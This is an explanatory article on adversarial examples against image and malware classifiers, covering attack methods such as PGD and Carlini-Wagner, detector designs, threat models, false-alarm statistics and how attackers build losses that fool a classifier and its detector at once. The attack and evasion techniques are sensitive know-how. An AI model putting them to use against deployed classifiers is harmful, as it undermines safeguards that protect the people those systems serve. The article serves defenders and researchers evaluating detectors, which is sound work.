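# Detecting adversarial examples: similarity, confidence and ensemble tests, and how attackers evade them

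## What adversarial examples are and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small limit so that a machine-learning model classifies it wrongly. For example, a photograph of a horse with each pixel made slightly lighter or darker still looks like a horse to a person, but a neural network labels it a truck. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though malware filters and other systems have the same weakness. A detector is a test that accepts or rejects each input before anyone uses the model's answer.

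### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

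$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. Logits of 5 for horse, 3 for deer and 0 for truck give probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if $C(x') \neq y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs $C(x') = t$ for a wrong class $t$ chosen in advance.

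An attacker's budget depends on how distance is measured. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an L-infinity budget limits each number separately but lets the attacker change all of them. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so an L2 budget allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. The most common benchmark setting on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

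Both distances are only rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget. They estimated that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

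### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why changes this small can matter, using only a linear model.

Suppose a linear model tells cats from dogs with a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, positive for cat and negative for dog. The image has 3,072 pixel values, and every weight in $w$ is either +0.05 or −0.05. The clean image scores 2.0, which the logistic function (softmax for two classes) converts to 88% confidence in "cat". The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 0.031. They lower every value that has a positive weight by this amount and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but all 3,072 together lower it by 4.8. The new score is −2.8, so the model classifies the image as "dog" with 94% confidence.

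In general the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image even when $\epsilon$, the largest change to a pixel, stays fixed. It also depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker had chosen each sign by coin toss, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.09.

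Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Networks attacked this way can be wrong with high confidence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 made a simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, a deeper network misclassified 87.15% of the images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

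### Two standard ways of making one

The idea of searching for such inputs with gradients is slightly older. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by following the gradient of the classifier's score within a maximum distance from the starting file. They also saw that an attacker should aim for a confident error, because the defender could shift the threshold slightly and undo an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary.

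Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would produce a chosen label, and found one for every image they tried. On MNIST, about half of the digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none were after far smaller adversarial changes.

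Later work mostly uses one of two methods. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the budget as fixed and looks for the most damaging change inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

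where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection, which for L-infinity just clips any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255 and steps of 2.

Attacks that take more steps lower accuracy further. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Restarting from new random points also helps the attacker. On MNIST, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. A defender who tests only against a weak attack will therefore overestimate the network's accuracy under stronger ones.

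Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that succeeds. For a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is the logit-margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If those logits are 8 and 6, the loss is 2, and gradient descent tries to reduce it. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The label doesn't change if $c$ is too low, and the image can end up far from the original if it is too high, so the attack uses binary search to find a good value.

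The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how confident the misclassification should be. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest other logit, so the result is only just misclassified. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than any other, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the next most likely class under softmax. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used library of attacks, writes the formula differently. It adds $\kappa$ to the gap between the highest other logit and the target's, and sets the minimum loss at zero, so the loss reaches zero only when the target's logit exceeds every other by at least $\kappa$. The two versions differ by a constant and have the same solutions.

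The choice of logits over probabilities matters because, near a clean image, the network is usually so confident that the softmax output hardly responds to small changes. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ there for one probability-based loss, against $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits both. In one comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, a margin loss succeeded on 44% of images when computed on probabilities and on all of them when computed on logits.

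PGD gives an attack's success rate at a stated perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gives the average distance an attacker must move an image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats both methods as starting points, which the attacker then adapts with a loss function designed for the specific defence.

### Why researchers turned to rejection

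The obvious remedy is a network that labels the altered image correctly. The method that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images as well as clean ones. Progress has been slow since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model at the 8/255 budget reaches 75.28%. That model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The average loss across the 98 models on that track is 12 points.

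Scale alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about the same as their human subjects. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This is a long extrapolation, and better algorithms could change it, but it helps explain why people looked for another approach.

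In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) report that researchers had failed to classify adversarial examples correctly and had turned to detecting them instead. They examined ten detectors, all from the previous year or so. Detection looks easier because a classifier has to recover the right label from a tampered image, while a detector only has to flag the tampering. Tramèr (2021) calls detection the "seemingly easier task", but disputes that it is much easier in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

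Most detectors compute a score for the input and reject the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Much of the research uses one of three kinds of score.

Similarity tests measure how close an input is to data the detector already has. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined measures how densely training images of the predicted class cluster around the input's activations in the network's last hidden layer. The idea is that an adversarial image classified as a truck should lie far from real trucks. Stateful tests compare the input with earlier queries, because an attacker who can only send images and see the network's outputs tends to send many near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) is a recent example.

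Confidence tests use the classifier's own output. The simplest version rejects any input whose top probability is too low. These tests require almost no computation, but an attacker can raise the confidence they rely on, which is the purpose of $\kappa$.

Disagreement tests obtain several answers for one input and reject the input if the answers differ too much. The answers may come from separately trained models, altered copies of the image, or one network with some units randomly switched off on each run. A clean image should get the same label every time, but an adversarial image may not, because it is tuned to a particular set of weights.

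Some detectors fall outside these families, in particular those that train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used three levels of attacker knowledge, adapted from Biggio and colleagues.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. Any useful detector should catch this kind of attack, which is called oblivious. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to everything, including the detector's parameters, and searches for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. This is the strongest form of adaptive attack, and recent papers test against it. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, runs PGD on an objective that rewards misclassification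 and penalises a high detection score. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. The attacker builds a substitute, uses full access to it to create adversarial examples, and submits them to the real system.

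The third route relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues, who measured it first, made adversarial images of digits for a linear classifier and gave them to a network with two hidden layers, which misclassified 35.9% of them. Random noise of the same strength caused no errors in that network. Transfer rates varied, however, and were as low as 2% between some pairs of models.

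An attacker can improve those odds by accepting a larger change. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one undefended network on each half, and attacked the second using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at an average L2 distance of 5.1, compared with about 2.05 for direct attacks on an undefended MNIST network. Keeping the model's parameters secret therefore forced the attacker to make larger changes but didn't prevent the attack.

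Separating attackers by how much they know also reduces the testing needed. A detector that misses oblivious attacks will miss better-informed ones too, and one that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker will withstand anyone who knows less. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for a detector that catches oblivious attacks but fails against a perfect-knowledge attacker.

### Counting a detector's errors

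The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. Both are needed to judge a detector, because moving the threshold generally raises or lowers them together. Carlini and Wagner trained one published detector, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, and got a true-positive rate of 81% at a false-positive rate of 28% against an oblivious attack. The same design had caught 99% of simpler attacks. At Carlini and Wagner's rates, a test on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 adversarial ones would reject 2,800 of the clean images and miss 1,900 of the adversarial ones. Real traffic is never split evenly, which makes the false alarms matter more.

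Both rates are averages over a fixed set of examples, but an attacker can search for one that the detector misses. Suppose a detector rejects 99 out of 100 altered versions of an image and accepts the last one, which the classifier gets wrong. The true-positive rate on that set is 99%, but an attacker who can find the accepted version succeeds every time.

Robust accuracy with detection is the measure that takes this into account. Write $f(x)$ for the output of classifier and detector together, which is either a label or the rejection symbol $\bot$. In Tramèr's definition, turned from an error rate into an accuracy, it is

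$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(x) = y \;\text{ and }\; f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon \,\right]$$

An image counts toward accuracy only if the system accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and also rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the perturbation budget. Under the first condition, a detector that rejects everything would have zero accuracy despite its perfect true-positive rate.

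Suppose a classifier mislabels 3 of 100 clean test images and the detector wrongly rejects 5 others, which leaves 92. For 20 of those, an attacker finds a change within the budget that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy with detection is then at most 72%. It could be lower, because nobody can try every allowed change to an image, and a better attack might break some of the remaining 72.

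## Setting requirements and thresholds: likely attackers, false alarms and base rates

Robust accuracy with detection counts every rejected attack as a success and every rejected clean input as a failure. In a working system, the importance of each depends on who the attackers are, how much access they have, and what happens to rejected inputs. Designers need to establish these facts before they choose a method, because they determine how many false alarms the system can tolerate, and that limit alone rules out many detectors.

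### Who attacks deployed systems

Some models are much more likely to be attacked than others. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a model for internal use is less likely to face evasion than a fraud-detection model, whose users may profit from fooling it.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call black-box attacks the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Recent black-box attacks typically take fewer than 1,000 queries.

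Many outsiders can't see the model's output, though. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe Facebook's spam defences, which look for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then judge the content. A spammer whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academic work often studies a model in isolation. Companies, however, run models inside larger pipelines like Facebook's.

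Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that check web pages for copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed 9,174 with uncertain classifications to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had mostly used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They had altered the company name in the logo on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped something on 20, none of which requires computing a gradient.

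The NIST taxonomy reports similar cases from face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A wig is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, because it changes far more of the image than any perturbation budget would allow.

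Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages on which the detector's verdict was uncertain. If an attacker had optimised a page for a confident error, as the parameter $\kappa$ allows, the detector would have firmly classified it as harmless and the analysts would never have seen it. The study therefore provides little evidence of how common such attacks are. The researchers also wrote that they could not be certain how the attackers had made the pages. When they presented the paper in 2023, they concluded "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

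Later work points the same way but does not fill that gap. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested disguises for malicious software packages and found them very effective against existing detectors. But training a detector on disguised packages improved its results on live data only slightly, which suggests that attackers have made limited use of those disguises so far. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new incidents.

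Deployed systems can be vulnerable even if attackers seem to show little interest in evading them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that researchers fooled a classifier in production at Google. It adds that an attacker without gradients could use much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best one. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors. The winners needed only 320 queries because they knew web pages well, but the work took two people 42 days.

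Cost probably explains much of the present pattern. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the optimisation is cheap, but that engineering a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious watermark is expensive. His argument is weaker now that AI agents can write much of that kind of software.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which attackers a defender should plan for. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, advise designers to assume an adaptive attacker in most cases and to test with white-box access where possible. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. It seems reasonable to run the white-box test either way, because it shows how the detector fails. The deployment decision can then be based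 on likely attacks, since a detector tuned to faint pixel noise may miss a cropped logo.

### What happens to a rejected input

Human review suits adversarial images fairly well, because an altered image of a horse still looks like a horse and a reviewer will usually label it correctly. However, staff time limits how many images can be reviewed. If a million images arrive each day and reviewers can check 500, the detector can reject at most 0.05% of them. The designer can choose the threshold to stay within that limit.

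Sending rejected inputs to a second model costs less, but the attacker can then target that model too. An adversarial example may transfer to the second model and make it answer wrongly, in which case the rejection has achieved nothing. The system's error count should therefore include the second model's mistakes.

Refusing a flagged input is the simplest response, but it also affects legitimate users whose inputs are flagged by mistake. Having to retake a photograph is a small nuisance, but being locked out of a bank account is a serious problem. An attacker who is refused immediately also learns that this version failed, which helps them search for one that passes. This is one reason to log queries. Facebook's system reveals less to attackers. It may ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA or wait, and it can respond differently to the same input at different times.

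### Choosing a threshold from clean data

Suppose a detector gives each input a score, and higher scores are more suspicious. To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the designer scores 10,000 clean inputs that weren't used in training and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which is the 99.9% quantile of the clean scores. The detector rejects anything above the threshold. Setting it this way requires no adversarial examples, so the designer doesn't have to guess which attack will come. The true-positive rate is then the fraction of adversarial examples that score above the threshold.

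The clean inputs must be separate from the training data, because a network usually fits its training images better than new ones, and their scores would make the threshold too strict. They must also be separate from the test data. Arp and colleagues warn that setting thresholds on the test set gives over-optimistic results, and that the resulting operating point may be hard to reproduce on real traffic.

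Even 10,000 inputs leave some uncertainty, since the threshold depends on the ten most extreme. If many designers each set a threshold this way, using their own 10,000 clean inputs from the same source, 95% of them would get an actual false-positive rate between about 0.05% and 0.17%.

A small test of the finished detector gives only a loose upper bound on its false-positive rate. Suppose the detector rejects none of 300 fresh clean inputs. If its true false-positive rate were $f$, the chance of this would be $(1-f)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $f$ is about 1%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ inputs with no false alarms, the 95% bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a false alarm. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects, and *Statistical design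 considerations for pilot studies* gives a version of the rule for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound from 300 inputs rises to about 1.5%. These bounds assume independent inputs, so they don't apply to 300 frames from one video.

### Conformal p-values

The quantile method has a close relative with a formal guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn any score into a p-value by ranking a new input against $n$ held-out clean ones. With higher scores more suspicious (they use the opposite sign), the formula is

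$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the clean scores and $\#$ counts how many are at least as high as the new one. If 4 of 999 clean inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector rejects any input whose p-value is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, and the guarantee is that

$$\Pr[\,p(x) \le \alpha\,] \le \alpha$$

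for a clean input from the same distribution. The proof rests on symmetry. If the new input comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it lands in the top five is 5 in 1,000. Nothing in this depends on how the score works, and even a poor score keeps the guarantee, although it will catch few attacks.

With $n$ clean inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 300 inputs that is 0.33%, so a detector set to a 0.1% false alarm rate would never reject anything. Rejecting at that rate requires at least 999 clean inputs.

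The guarantee is also an average over all the clean sets the designer might have drawn. A designer has only one set, and Bates and colleagues show that an unlucky set can keep the actual false-positive rate above $\alpha$ for as long as it is in use. They propose a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of designers, such as 95%, at every level of $\alpha$ at once. With this p-value, the detector can miss more outliers.

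Statisticians call the held-out inputs a calibration set, but the method, unlike techniques such as temperature scaling, does not correct the classifier's confidence. A p-value of 0.005 does not mean the input has a 0.5% chance of being clean, because that chance depends on how common attacks are.

The more serious weakness is that the guarantee requires new clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the old ones. A new camera, a change of season or a different compression setting can break this condition, and the false-positive rate can then take any value. Such shifts were common in the phishing logs. Apruzzese and colleagues set aside about 4,500 of the 4,600 inputs they reviewed. These inputs differed from the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo, and had nothing in common with adversarial examples. There is no guarantee at all against an attacker, who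 can search for an altered input with an unremarkable score.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the true-positive and false-positive rates are $t$ and $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

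$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real attacks depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the true-positive rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95 of them with a 1% false-positive rate. About 0.94% of its alarms are real attacks. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

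| False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The table keeps the true-positive rate at 95% throughout, which makes the lower rows look better than they would in practice, because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. If the detector caught only 60 attacks at the 0.1% setting, 5.7% of alarms would be real. Any comparison should therefore take the true-positive and false-positive rates from the same threshold and the same data. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) makes this a requirement for intrusion detection.

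Some published detectors have fallen far short of these figures. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors trained on examples of attacks and found that, on CIFAR-10, a 70% true-positive rate came with a 40% false-positive rate. On the million inputs above, a detector with those rates would catch 70 attacks and raise about 400,000 false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and that rates of 1 in 1,000 were rare. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives on live data than its developers expected. They eventually traced this to the rarity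 of attacks.

Whether a given false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how harmful the errors are. In the simplest version of Raff and colleagues' model for robust classifiers, all errors are equally harmful, every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on clean inputs. If the ordinary classifier has accuracy $A$ and a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only if it gives up less than $A \times p$ in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, that is 0.95 percentage points. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model gives up 5.9 points on clean images, so on these assumptions it is worth using only if more than about 6% of inputs are attacks.

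The same reasoning applies to a detector. In the million-input example, it prevents 95 successful attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio falls to about 11. Such ratios are plausible for some systems. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may compel them to, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad, and the two losses can differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation assumes that the true-positive rate stays at 95% once attackers know about the detector.

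Defenders can also directly control the share of alarms that are false. For large batches, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the expected value of this share, called the false discovery rate, as the natural measure of error. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method that adjusts the cut-off to the batch, controls this rate when used with conformal p-values. But the procedure needs a lot of clean data. If about 100 of a million inputs raise alarms, keeping the false discovery rate to 10% requires p-values of 0.00001 or less, which are possible only with about 100,000 held-out clean inputs.

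Some other ways of pooling p-values fail because every p-value in the batch relies on the same held-out clean set. Fisher's test, for example, combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. At its usual setting, it should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but Bates and colleagues calculated that the rate would be 20.5% with three times as many new inputs as held-out ones.

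### What the ROC curve hides

Researchers often summarise a detector by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

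The AUC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Few systems could run at a false-positive rate of 20% or more, yet those rates account for most of the area. Rates below 0.1%, where a busy system might have to operate, contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC.

Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose the first gives 60% of adversarial examples a higher score than any clean input, and its scores for the other 40% are distributed like those of clean inputs. The second scores every adversarial example above 80% of clean inputs and below the remaining 20%. Both have an AUC of 0.8. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 60% of attacks and the second catches none.

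Two detection methods with similar AUCs can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares ways of guessing whether a record was in a model's training data, which is also a detection problem. Two of them had an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but at very low false-positive rates one found 2.76% of the training records and the other found far fewer.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), on the same problem, recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and drawing the curve on logarithmic axes to make the low end visible. Arp and colleagues suggest computing the area under the curve only up to a false-positive rate that the system could tolerate, and *LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial area of this kind. Arp and colleagues also favour precision-recall curves, which plot precision (the share of alarms that are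 real) against the true-positive rate. These curves account for the base rate only if the test data contain a realistic proportion of attacks. Test sets made up half of attacks, which are common in research, make precision look far better than it would be in use.

### False alarms from several tests

Designers often combine tests, hoping one will catch what another misses. If the system rejects an input whenever any test does, the false alarms accumulate. Ten independent tests with a false-positive rate of 1% each all accept a clean input with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. Together they reject about 9.6% of clean inputs, or roughly 95,600 false alarms in the million-input example.

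Real tests are seldom independent, because an unusual but harmless image tends to trigger several at once. This overlap lowers the combined false-positive rate, which would be only 1% if ten tests with 1% rates all rejected the same clean images. The combined rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, so a designer who wants at most 1% overall can set each of the ten tests to 0.1%, although each will then miss more attacks. It is usually better to measure the combined rate on clean data and adjust the thresholds together.

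Repeated use raises a person's chance of a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who submits ten unrelated photographs has a 9.6% chance of at least one rejection.

Requiring every test to agree before rejecting an input lowers the false alarm rate. Two independent tests that each reject 1% of clean inputs would together reject only 0.01%, but an attacker would need to evade only one test.

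## How an attacker adapts to a detector

An attacker who knows that a system has a detector must make one image meet two requirements. The classifier has to give it the wrong label, and the detector has to accept it. If $s(x')$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ the threshold above which it rejects, an attacker with target class $t$ needs

$$C(x') = t, \qquad s(x') \le \tau, \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

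PGD enforces the last condition by clipping pixels that stray too far. It can't enforce the other two this way, because the images that a neural network accepts don't form a simple region to clip to. This makes a detector harder to attack properly than a classifier alone, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, so a weak detector can survive a poorly designed attack.

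### A joint objective

Gradient descent lowers one number at a time, so the usual approach is to add the two requirements together and minimise

$$\ell(x') + \lambda \max(s(x') - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\ell$ is a classifier loss such as the logit margin. The second term measures how far the detector's score exceeds its threshold and is zero for any image the detector accepts. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

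Carlini and Wagner found a way to avoid the separate term when the detector is a second neural network. They treated "adversarial" as one more class. With $N$ real classes, classifier logits $Z_F$ and a detector logit $Z_D$ that is positive for suspicious inputs, they defined

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

The combined classifier $G$ keeps the original classifier's logits and adds an "adversarial" class, whose score is the highest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's logit. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps this score on the same scale as the others. Suppose the logits are 8 for horse, 6 for deer and 1 for truck. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the "adversarial" class has the highest score, 1.5 × 8 = 12, and $G$ rejects the input. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the "adversarial" class scores 0.5 × 8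 = 4, and the label stays "horse". This works as long as the highest logit is positive. An ordinary attack on $G$ with "truck" as its target must make "truck" score higher than "horse", "deer" and "adversarial", so any successful attack fools the classifier and passes the detector.

They tried this on a detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues, a network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of oblivious attacks. The attack on $G$ succeeded every time, at a mean L2 distance of 2.31, about 13% more than the 2.05 needed against the undefended model. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

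The same construction defeated the detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance between the adversarial and original images rose by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still couldn't see the difference.

### How a poor loss function makes a detector look strong

An attack with a joint objective can fail even when the detector is weak. Suppose the classifier's loss has a gradient of length 1 and the detector's term has one of length 0.001. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$ on the detector's term, the sum is almost exactly the classifier's gradient. The search fools the classifier but barely changes the detector's score, so the tester concludes that the detector catches nearly everything. Setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 would correct this at the start, but the gradients' lengths can change during the search. *USAD* subtracts its detection statistic from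 the classifier's loss without any weight, so the balance depends on the relative sizes of the two terms.

One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked measures how much a network's answers vary under dropout. Their extra-class attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector computes its score from probabilities, which are as badly scaled here as in an attack on a classifier alone. After they rewrote the loss in terms of logits, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

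Scaling can also weaken an attack on the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose designers had written their own version of PGD without the step that takes the sign of the gradient. This attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a margin loss, although success rates for the two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. When a classifier is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller, so without the sign step the attack hardly changes the image.

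An attack can also fail when its search works perfectly, if the loss can be improved without getting closer to evading the defense. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. In one defense they studied, each class has its own detector, and an image classified as "truck" is checked only by the truck detector. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true class. It could therefore raise the deer detector's score while the classifier said "truck", which didn't help because the deer detector wasn't used. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class, fooled the classifier into choosing it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 30% to 11%.

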